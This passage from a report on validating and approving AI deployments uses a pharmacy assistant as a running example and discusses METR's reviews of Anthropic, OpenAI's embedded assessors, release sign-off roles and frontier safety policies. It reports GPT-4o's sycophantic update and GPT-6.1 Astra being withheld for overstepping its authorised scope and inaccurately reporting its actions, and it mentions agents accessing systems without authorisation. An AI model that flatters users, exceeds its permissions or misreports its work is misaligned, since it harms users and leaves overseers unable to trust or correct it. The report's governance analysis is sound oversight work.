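|---|---|---|---|
| Separate internal team | Limited: a different manager but the same employer | Almost everything, including unfinished work | Days, so it can check every gate |
| Internal audit | Greater, if the auditors report to the board | Broad, including records of who decided what | Weeks or months |
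| Outside evaluator | Potentially the greatest, but the developer often chooses the evaluator | Whatever the agreement allows | Weeks or months, plus time to negotiate |

Banks have the longest experience with the first arrangement. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance calling for "effective challenge" of the models banks use, for example to set credit limits. This meant critical analysis by objective, informed people who could identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. The challengers needed the right incentives, enough expertise and enough influence. Influence is the easiest of these to check afterwards. If the pharmacy's validator has raised ten serious objections and the product team has acted on none, the objections were poor or the challenge is ineffective.

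US regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces a version that still discusses validation, monitoring and vendor products, but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The new guidance is not enforceable, and the regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

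A bank that launches a chat assistant can't rely on the current guidance for how to validate it. *SR 26-2 / OCC Bulletin 2026-13*, a guide for firms that use Microsoft's Copilot assistant, suggests that they keep applying the 2011 principles. That seems right, because effective challenge doesn't depend on the kind of model. But the bank should present this as its own policy, because the OCC has withdrawn the 2011 document.

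Internal auditors look at how the organisation made its decisions as well as at the test results. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues (2020) set out a method for this in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, with five stages that an organisation completes before launch:

1. Scoping: the auditors establish what the system is for, which principles apply and whom it could harm.
2. Mapping: they work out who built each part and who else has a stake in it, and interview people.
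3. Artifact collection: they gather the documents that the team should have produced, such as model cards and records of the data.
4. Testing: they try the system themselves, including with deliberate attempts to make it fail.
5. Reflection: they compare what they found with the principles from the first stage, and agree on a plan for the remaining risks.

The third stage often produces findings before anyone runs a test. If the pharmacy's auditors ask why the filter's sensitivity was set as it was and nobody can explain, they have found that someone made a safety decision without recording the reasons. The method's weakness is that the auditors still work for a company that profits from the launch. Even if they find a problem and report it accurately, management can take no action.

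The arrangements work well together. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with an internal review and an outside review by METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could compare what the public would read with what Anthropic knew. A reasonable division of labour is for an internal team to check every gate, auditors to confirm once a year that it does so, and outsiders to examine the most severe risks. The pharmacy chain, which has no internal review team, could pay a hospital pharmacist and a security tester for a few days each.

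### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from several other kinds of misalignment. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch errors but is hardly independent, since Claude is Anthropic's own model.

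Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's outside view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not change any conclusions.

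METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

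An approver who read only that METR agreed wouldn't know that its conclusion depends on the models' limited abilities, and so may not hold for the next model. A conclusion that depended on good alignment might last longer. METR's reason could also be wrong if the models have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, a possibility that Anthropic lists among the report's limitations. Similarly, if few dangerous doses reach parents only because a pharmacist answers almost every question about children, the pharmacy chain has learned little about the model and can't use that result to justify loosening the filter.

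METR had much more access for its next two reports, in November. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that this time Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster.

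Deeper access therefore gave METR a better basis for its judgement but left outsiders less able to check it. METR partly made up for this by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff now have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. The lack of a veto is a real concession, but the November reports show how much a developer can still withhold through redaction.

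### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI announced a similar but narrower arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026. Staff from four organisations will examine its models from inside the company. The scope of each assessment appears in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the extracts from OpenAI's text in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

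| Assessor | Question | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developer, and would anyone detect it? | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal about problems in training? | Embedded researchers who use Goodfire's own analysis software |
| METR | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far? | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
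| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks? | Six weeks; a handful of models, including at least one internal one, with their unedited reasoning |

OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

The access falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators in September. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't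 approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The objection about Slack is strong because assessors can request any document they know about, but they learn which documents exist largely from what employees tell one another. An engineer's message that a test "looks wrong again" might be the only sign of a result that was never reported.

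Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Disagreements go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go directly to the committee. There is no outside arbitrator, so Transluce's best protection is its right to publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

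OpenAI's protocols for conflicts of interest include disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role, by contrast, resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Its work may well make models safer, but an approver should count it as help with development rather than as independent validation.

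Under the publication terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an OpenAI employee reveals something in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

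Transluce controls the wording of its report but is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This keeps an important subject from the public, because the main model in the July break-in at Hugging Face was internal-only. The board's committee will receive the complete version.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is normal practice for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. Publishing a finding that a safety test is badly designed helps attackers much less, and a long delay mainly spares the developer embarrassment. The agreement should set a date after which the assessor may publish, whether or not the developer has fixed the problem.

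### Too little time, and too much power for the developer

Outside evaluators often get the model late. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testers' time from months to days. METR also had less time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than with an earlier model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, so the rushed results probably understated what the models could do. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

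A developer can give evaluators more time by letting them start on an unfinished version. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of o3 had received both early versions and the final candidates for launch. This helps, but a tester who spends three weeks on an early version and two days on the final one has mostly tested a version that customers will never use. A system card should therefore state how many days each outside group had with each version, so that readers can compare this with the claims based on the results.

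Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. Even with more time, an evaluator who only sends questions to a finished model can't find out whether the developer's monitors cover every internal use or how staff respond to an alert.

The developer's power over the evaluator is harder to fix. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

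METR's record is better than that criticism suggests. It published an unflattering review of Anthropic's report while Anthropic held a veto, so the ties have not stopped it from publishing criticism. But outsiders see only the reviews that developers allowed to be published. If a developer had vetoed a harsher review, or not invited a harsher evaluator, the public record would look the same. Gyges is also right that METR can criticise a release but has no authority to stop it.

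Evaluators can still insist on better terms, most importantly the right to disclose whether a veto or redaction affected their conclusions. METR used this right in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to tell readers that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. Working with several developers also helps, because the evaluator then depends less on each one. Someone other than the developer could choose the evaluator, such as a regulator or an industry body funded by a fee from every member. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, so they will at least be unable to opt out of being audited.

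### When a deployer cannot inspect the model

The pharmacy chain can't read its supplier's training records or send staff to work in the supplier's office. It can ask for contract terms that make up for some of this, ideally before signing:

- The supplier names the exact version of the model, keeps it available for at least six months and gives 30 days' notice of any change, including changes to its own filters.
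- It passes on the full reports of outside evaluators, with their statements about access and redactions.
- It tells the chain within three days about any serious failure that could affect medical answers.
- It permits red teaming, so that hundreds of questions about overdoses don't lead it to suspend the chain's account.
- The chain can leave without penalty if the supplier breaks any of these terms.

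If a large supplier offers a small chain only its standard contract, the chain can compare suppliers on these points and record each missing term as a gap in the risk register.

The chain can answer the validator's questions about its own system by running its own tests, whatever the supplier discloses. These tests can also detect a change that the supplier hasn't announced. Suppose the chain runs the same 200 questions every night, and the assistant normally fails to ask for a child's weight in 2% of them, or about four. If a new version fails to ask in 10%, the count rises to about 20, and someone will notice the next morning. The nightly run is far too small to measure the rate of dangerous doses, because even a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would produce an average of only 0.2 in 200 questions. The chain therefore uses the nightly run to detect changes, and repeats the full test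 when it finds one.

Contracts and tests won't reveal everything about a model that the chain can't inspect, so the chain can also limit how much depends on the model. For example, ordinary software could block every answer that contains a dose and display the dosing table from the official leaflet instead. How often the model makes up doses would then hardly matter. The search could still fetch the wrong leaflet and a tired parent could still misread the table, but the chain can test for both without the supplier's help.

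## Who approves release, and on what grounds

Once the validators have reported, the pharmacy chain has a risk register, test results and an independent opinion on how far to trust them. Someone has to read all this and decide whether customers may use the assistant. The chain should make clear long before then who that person is, who advises them and who can overrule them.

### Five roles

| Role | What the person does | At the pharmacy chain |
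|---|---|---|
| Risk owner | Manages one risk and keeps its register entry accurate | Ruth Adeyemi, chief pharmacist, for children's doses |
| Tester | Runs the tests and reports every result | A pharmacist outside the product team |
| Adviser | Reads the evidence and recommends a decision, with reasons | The hospital pharmacist and security tester who validated the evidence |
| Approver | Accepts the residual risk or refuses to | Colin Baird, medical director |
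| Overseer | Checks how the approver decides, and can reverse a decision | The board's safety committee |

A small company may not have five people to spare, and some roles can be combined with little harm. For example, the tester for one product can advise on another. The most important combination to avoid is risk owner and approver. Adeyemi has spent months getting the filter to work, so if she also approved the release, she would be judging her own work. A risk owner who runs the tests has a similar problem, because she can decide that a bad run was a technical fault and leave it out.

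When the same person advises on a release and approves it, the case against release is usually missing from the record, because people rarely write down objections they weighed alone. If the approver also chairs the committee that oversees release decisions, an adviser who thinks the approver is making a serious mistake has nobody else to raise it with.

A company with only three suitable people should make each of them either the approver, the risk owner or the tester, with no one holding two roles, and pay an outsider for a few days of advice.

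### Why one person should sign

Under NIST's framework, executive leadership should take responsibility for decisions about AI risk (Govern 2.3), and the organisation should determine whether deployment should proceed (Manage 1.1). A nine-member executive committee could satisfy both items. There is a good case for being stricter and requiring a single named person.

Suppose a committee of seven approves the pharmacy assistant. The head of security votes yes because the chief pharmacist seems comfortable with the doses. The chief pharmacist votes yes because security hasn't objected to the purchase look-up. The lawyer assumes both have read the safety case. The minutes record that the committee was content to proceed, but no member has personally decided that two dangerous answers a year is acceptable. If a child is later hurt, all seven can truthfully say they relied on the others.

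The committee can still meet, argue and recommend. Baird then signs, and he knows beforehand that he will have to explain the decision.

An approver's signature means little unless they can stop the release without permission from anyone whose targets depend on the launch. A product manager who signs the form but can't move the launch date takes the blame for a decision they don't control. Useful checks are when the approver last refused or delayed a release, and how long they had to read the evidence. Someone who received 200 pages on Monday evening for a Tuesday launch hasn't had time to assess them, so they haven't really approved the release.

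The main objection to having a single approver is that one person can be wrong, ill or easy to pressure. Naming a deputy deals with illness. Written advice and an overseer help with the other two problems but do not remove them.

Health IT in England provides a working model of sign-off by a named person. NHS England has two linked safety standards, DCB0129 for organisations that make health IT systems and DCB0160 for those that deploy them, a division similar to that between AI developers and deployers. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer who is an experienced clinician with current professional registration and knowledge of risk management. The officer reviews and approves the clinical safety case, while senior managers remain responsible for providing staff and resources. The widely used versions of the standards date from 2018 and NHS England has been reviewing them,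 so a team should check which version is in force before citing a clause.

Registration gives the officer a personal reason not to sign a safety case they know to be false, because a doctor or pharmacist who does so can be held to account by a professional regulator. Most software managers have no such regulator. However, the officer is usually an employee or paid contractor of the organisation, and approving the safety case is a narrower power than controlling the launch. The pharmacy chain could add this accountability by having a registered pharmacist sign the safety case for children's doses before Baird decides on release.

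### OpenAI's written rules

An appendix to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets out who decides on deployment. Staff submit their reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or, if it finds them inadequate, propose stronger ones or a more limited deployment. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

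OpenAI also specifies that its leaders can decide without the advisory group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster". This is sensible, because advisers who could block a launch by never finishing their advice would have the approver's power without having to sign anything. But it also lets a leader in a hurry skip the advice, probably on the launch that needs it most. A deployer could do better by giving advisers a deadline. If the approver goes ahead without their advice, this should be recorded, and the overseer should be told the same day.

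The advisers' independence is a weaker point. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and decide whom to reappoint. An adviser who recommends against a valuable launch therefore relies on the leaders they have just opposed for reappointment. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a recommendation could also hide disagreement among members.

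Other provisions help expose a bad decision. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports the group receives and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information, and can report a suspected breach of the framework.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 refers readers back to the 2025 appendix for the details of who decides. It adds a written justification for accepting each model's systemic risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It also makes the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing those risks for EU purposes.

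In August 2026, OpenAI began rewriting the April 2025 text, most of which dates back to 2023, according to Axios. OpenAI wants the new version to cover training as well as deployment. On 1 September, it still applied the old thresholds to Astra, and four weeks later it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for training.

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the "Critical" level. For cybersecurity, the 2025 text also required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Astra reached that level, and OpenAI released it on 3 September, before finishing the update. OpenAI paused some work and added protections before the release, but the approver was applying a standard that the company was still developing, and outsiders had no settled text to judge the decision against.

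AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) raises a related objection to OpenAI's standard for safeguards, "sufficiently minimize". It argues that the phrase could describe the right standard for any dangerous capability, because it doesn't specify how sure the company has to be. The pharmacy's limit of two dangerous answers a year may be wrong, but Baird can tell when the evidence fails to meet it. For a frontier model, a finding named in advance, such as a tester obtaining complete instructions for a known weapon, could likewise show that the evidence falls short.

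### How four companies divide the decision

METR lists accountability, through internal and external oversight, among the elements common to frontier safety policies. The policies differ considerably in who approves release, as the table shows. Its rows for Anthropic and Google DeepMind draw partly on *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on the forum LessWrong, and the row for Microsoft on that company's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025.

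| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a designee | The board |
| Anthropic | Internal and outside experts who comment on the evidence | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, together | The board; high-risk cases go to it and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose the board |
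| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold | One or more governance councils, such as the AGI Safety Council | No specific person or body named |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and recommend how to deploy it | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | The board, through its general oversight |

All four rows describe rules from 2025. Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026 and weakened its commitment to pause training, so anyone relying on the Anthropic row should compare it with the newer text.

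Only OpenAI's rules give the final decision to a single person. Anthropic's pair is a reasonable alternative if both have to agree, since each can stop a release and neither can avoid responsibility by being one of many. Google DeepMind's wording makes it hardest to hold anyone accountable. It refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and gives three councils as examples, joined by "and/or", so an outsider can't tell in advance which council will decide or who on it will answer for the result. Microsoft's officers can delegate, which is practical for a company with many products, but the delegate's name then has to be in the record.

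### What the approver can decide

An approver who can only say yes or no will tend to say yes, because "no" sounds like the end of the project. There should be five options:

- Approve: release the tested version for the stated use.
- Approve with conditions: release it, provided that named people do specific things by specific dates.
- Restrict: release it to fewer people or with fewer functions.
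- Delay: wait for a particular missing result.
- Stop: abandon the system or remove the feature.

An approver who delays release should state a reason that new evidence could resolve. If Baird asks only for "more assurance", the team may come back a week later with a longer presentation but no new results. Any condition of release should also be specific enough to show whether the team has met it, which a promise to "keep improving Polish" is not.

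The decision record states what the approver decided, for which version, on what evidence and for how long. It should also list open risks and any dissent. Here is an invented record for the gate before the pharmacy's pilot.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Restrict. A random 5% of website visitors may use the assistant, in English only |
| Approver and date | Colin Baird, medical director, 18 January 2027 |
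| Version | 0.7, confirmed against the number that the live system reports |
| Evidence | Children's doses, filter off: two dangerous answers to 7,800 new questions (three allowed). Filter: caught all 60 known mistakes. Polish: 94% of answers correct and complete (97% required). Validators' report of 12 January |
| Residual risk accepted | Up to about two dangerous answers a year at full use, and far fewer during the pilot |
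| Open risks | No pharmacist is on duty from 10 pm to 7 am. The supplier gives only ten days' notice of model changes |
| Dissent | The hospital pharmacist would exclude children's doses until the chain has seen how parents phrase their questions. One member of the methadone panel would exclude methadone |
| Reply to dissent | Parents turned away may ask a general chatbot that has no filter, so the chain will answer them under close review. Most of the panel accepted answers about methadone once the needless warnings had gone, and version 0.7 no longer gives them |
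| Conditions | At night, the assistant shows a phone number instead of a child's dose (Adeyemi, before launch). Pharmacists read every answer about children's doses the same day (Adeyemi, throughout the pilot) |
| Expiry | 15 March 2027, or immediately if any component changes |

The advisers should write the dissent themselves, because an approver's paraphrase will usually be milder than the original. The hospital pharmacist may well be right. Her objection is that the test questions came from people who already knew what a good question looks like, and having 7,800 of them doesn't fix that. Baird's reason for overruling her depends on pharmacists reading the answers every day, so if they fall behind, the assistant should stop discussing children's doses.

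Because the approval has an expiry date, the assistant goes off on 15 March unless Baird signs again, even if everyone forgets the date. This gives the product team a strong incentive to bring him the evidence. Without an expiry date, the assistant would stay on indefinitely under a decision about a pilot.

The chain should also record refusals. Otherwise a team that Baird has turned down can rename the project and take it to another director, who won't know about the refusal.

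### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published a frank account of an approval that went wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On the night of 27 April OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

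According to OpenAI's account of 2 May, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believed that, together, the changes had weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

The people who approved the launch had three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it indicated |
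|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Good results, but no launch test measured flattery |
| A trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers who tried the model by hand | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

OpenAI considered whether the testers' impressions alone were reason enough to withhold the update. It released the update because the users' response was positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

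The user trial deserved much less weight than it got. People tend to enjoy flattery, so a model that flatters them will do well in a test of whether they like it. The update had also been trained partly on users' ratings, so the trial was likely to reward the same fault the training had introduced. The testers' unease was vague, but it was the only evidence that didn't depend on pleasing users.

OpenAI framed its choice as either launching the update, which the numbers supported, or withholding it because some testers felt uneasy. A short delay would have been better. OpenAI could have asked the uneasy testers for their ten worst conversations, written a test from them and used it to compare the old and new versions. That might have taken a few days, and waiting for a change in the model's personality would have harmed nobody.

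In response, OpenAI now requires explicit approval of a model's behaviour for each launch. It treats problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, build tests for flattery, let some users try new versions early and give feedback, and announce even subtle updates.

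OpenAI had revised its Preparedness Framework only ten days before the launch, but the framework probably wouldn't have stopped it, because flattery isn't on the list of tracked capabilities. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi made a similar complaint about the removal of persuasion from that list, arguing that society needs to respond to the problem but OpenAI is still responsible for its part. Approvers therefore need a way to stop a launch over a harm that has no category yet.

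### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, after the Wall Street Journal reported the decision. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this ability against unauthorised behaviour.

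Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. These faults are worse together than separately. If an agent deletes the wrong files but admits it, the user can restore them from a backup. If it gives a false report about permitted work, the user may lose only some time. But if it deletes the wrong files and gives a false report, the user may not find out until the backup has expired.

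This decision fits the promises that OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update, because deception and unreliability stopped a launch. Approval would also have looked especially bad at the time. Associated Press reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation.

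Researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly approved of the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it strange that people were debating it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford pointed out that OpenAI hadn't publicly defined the two behaviours, and wanted a way to find out how companies reach such decisions.

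In August, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite its lower self-harm score, but in September it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over two lower alignment scores. Both decisions could be right. Sol had a live trial that seemed reassuring, while with Astra the concern was that an agent that exceeds its authority can damage systems belonging to people who never chose to use it. But without the pass marks, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both models or decided each case by how it felt at the time. Even a short published record of each decision would show which it did.

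Barez also warns whoever approves the next version that training a model to do better on the two tests it failed doesn't necessarily remove the cause, so the developer needs evidence that the improvement holds elsewhere. Baronchelli would add tests with many agents at once, because his research shows that a group's behaviour can't always be predicted by testing one agent alone. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. An approver in that position should ask for new tests of both kinds before accepting that the problem has gone.

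### Leaders who profit from the launch

At OpenAI, the chief executive both accepts the risk and runs the business. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that the company is heading for a large stock market flotation and that its annualised revenue has passed $40 billion. Every month of delay to a flagship model is expensive, and the chief executive has to explain the delay to investors.

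AI Lab Watch expects OpenAI to do whatever its leaders want, and doubts that the advisory group, the board or its safety committee would object successfully. An earlier version of the framework promised audits by independent third parties, and AI Lab Watch accuses OpenAI of ignoring that promise. The 2025 version provides for outside evaluation only where OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it, which AI Lab Watch calls weaker but more honest.

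The best reply to the claim that OpenAI's safety process is only for show is that its leaders have since stopped a planned launch. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits the company for this, and the decision does count against the claim. But it was a fairly mild test, because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and released a successor to the withheld model within two months. A refusal that gave a rival a six-month lead would be much stronger evidence.

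OpenAI's board can reverse a release, so critics inside the company can take their objections there. The embedded outside assessors that OpenAI announced in November can't refuse a release. They make a bad approval easier to detect but don't reduce the approver's power.

Jackson accepts that the Astra decision was probably right but objects to a private company making it. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, wants governments rather than AI companies to set enforceable limits. OpenAI has itself called for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment. Such institutions would fix the information problem, but they could only advise if they had no power to stop a model's release.

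If a public body approved releases instead of the company, it would need people who understand the models, and it might take months to reach decisions that a company can make in days. It could also come under pressure from politicians who want their own country to win. For most systems, including the pharmacy's assistant, a named approver inside the organisation is good enough, because the harm is limited and the people responsible can observe and correct it. The case for an outside veto is strongest for models that could cause a catastrophe for people who are neither customers nor shareholders, because the leaders who approve such a model get most of the gains and bear very little of the possible loss.

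### What happens if a rival releases first

In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
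- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning concerns marginal risk, the risk that one release adds to what already exists. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, strict limits on OpenAI's model inconvenience honest users and stop few attackers.

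That argument is weaker than it looks, because two unprotected models can be more dangerous than one. Suppose a rival's model is hard to install and has 100,000 users, while OpenAI's has hundreds of millions. Loosening the safeguards on OpenAI's model would give the same ability to far more people, including many who would never have looked for the rival's. Attackers could also use one model to solve problems that the other can't. OpenAI's first condition, applied strictly, should therefore rule out most adjustments.

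The third condition requires OpenAI's safeguards to stay stronger than the rival's, but it still lets OpenAI weaken them a lot. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of attacks and the rival's block 60%. The third condition alone would let OpenAI go down to 61%. If the rival has a similar clause and a third company releases a system with even weaker safeguards, both could lower theirs again without breaking their own rules. A fixed minimum that applied regardless of what rivals did would prevent this, but the clause doesn't include one.

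AI Lab Watch broadly approves of the clause. It doesn't trust OpenAI to stay safer than its rivals, but it thinks a promise to loosen safeguards only in public is better than the likely alternative, in which a company under pressure loosens them quietly. It also thinks the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. This approval seems justified for the second condition, which is the most valuable of the three because outsiders can check it. The other two depend on OpenAI's assessment of its own risk and of a competitor's product.

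Competitors can influence an approval even if OpenAI never uses the clause, because the advisory group already considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The decision record should therefore state how much of the case for release depends on what competitors have done. If most of it does, the approver is accepting a risk that the company would have refused a year earlier.

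OpenAI appears to recognise that one company can't solve this alone. Its October 2026 policy paper proposes that frontier developers slow down together and that governments change the incentives. In the meantime, the pharmacy chain may face the same pressure on a smaller scale if a competitor launches an assistant without a pharmacist behind it. That launch would not change how many dangerous answers the chain's own assistant gives to parents.

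### The dispute over the Preparedness team

Approvers depend on the people who gather and interpret the evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. The reported disbanding came weeks after the company's models had broken into Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW that the team still existed, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

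The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggest, and mostly over whether a team still exists when its work is spread across other teams. TNW reports as undisputed that OpenAI assigned responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff within existing teams. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

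There are decent arguments for spreading responsibility for risk across departments. When there is a central risk team, other departments can send it warnings and then forget about them, and its members may know less about a model than the people who built it. Specialists who sit with the engineers hear about problems sooner.

The drawback is that an expert on cyber risk may now work beside people who badly want the model to ship. Risks that span several subjects can also be missed. The July break-in involved hacking ability, cooperating agents and a badly isolated test environment, and three specialists could each have considered their own part tolerable. One person has to put the parts together before the approver sees them. According to OpenAI, that person is Jain, so she both manages the risk assessments and speaks for the company on whether a model passed.

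Jan Leike, who led an earlier OpenAI safety team before leaving in 2024, told the Financial Times that the company was ignoring safety in favour of attractive products. The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra two months after the reorganisation is evidence against the strongest version of that charge, because someone in the new structure reported bad results to the people in charge, who acted on them. The decision doesn't show whether the old team would have reported the problem earlier.

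TNW suggested in August that a test of OpenAI would be whether it announced its next pause or somebody else discovered it. The results so far are mixed. OpenAI itself disclosed the September pause in training, but the public first heard about GPT-6.1 Astra from a newspaper.

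## When to reopen an approval, and what the law requires

Colin Baird's approval of the pharmacy's pilot covers version 0.7, a random 5% of website visitors, and questions in English. If any of these changes, customers are using something he hasn't approved. Reopening the approval means he has to decide again about whatever the change affects, although the assistant can sometimes keep running while he does.

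### Events that should reopen an approval

| Event | Example | How the chain finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Changed model | The supplier replaces the model | The supplier's notice, or a jump in the failures on the nightly 200 questions |
| Changed instructions or tools | Marketing adds a line that recommends the chain's own brand | The live version number no longer matches the approved one |
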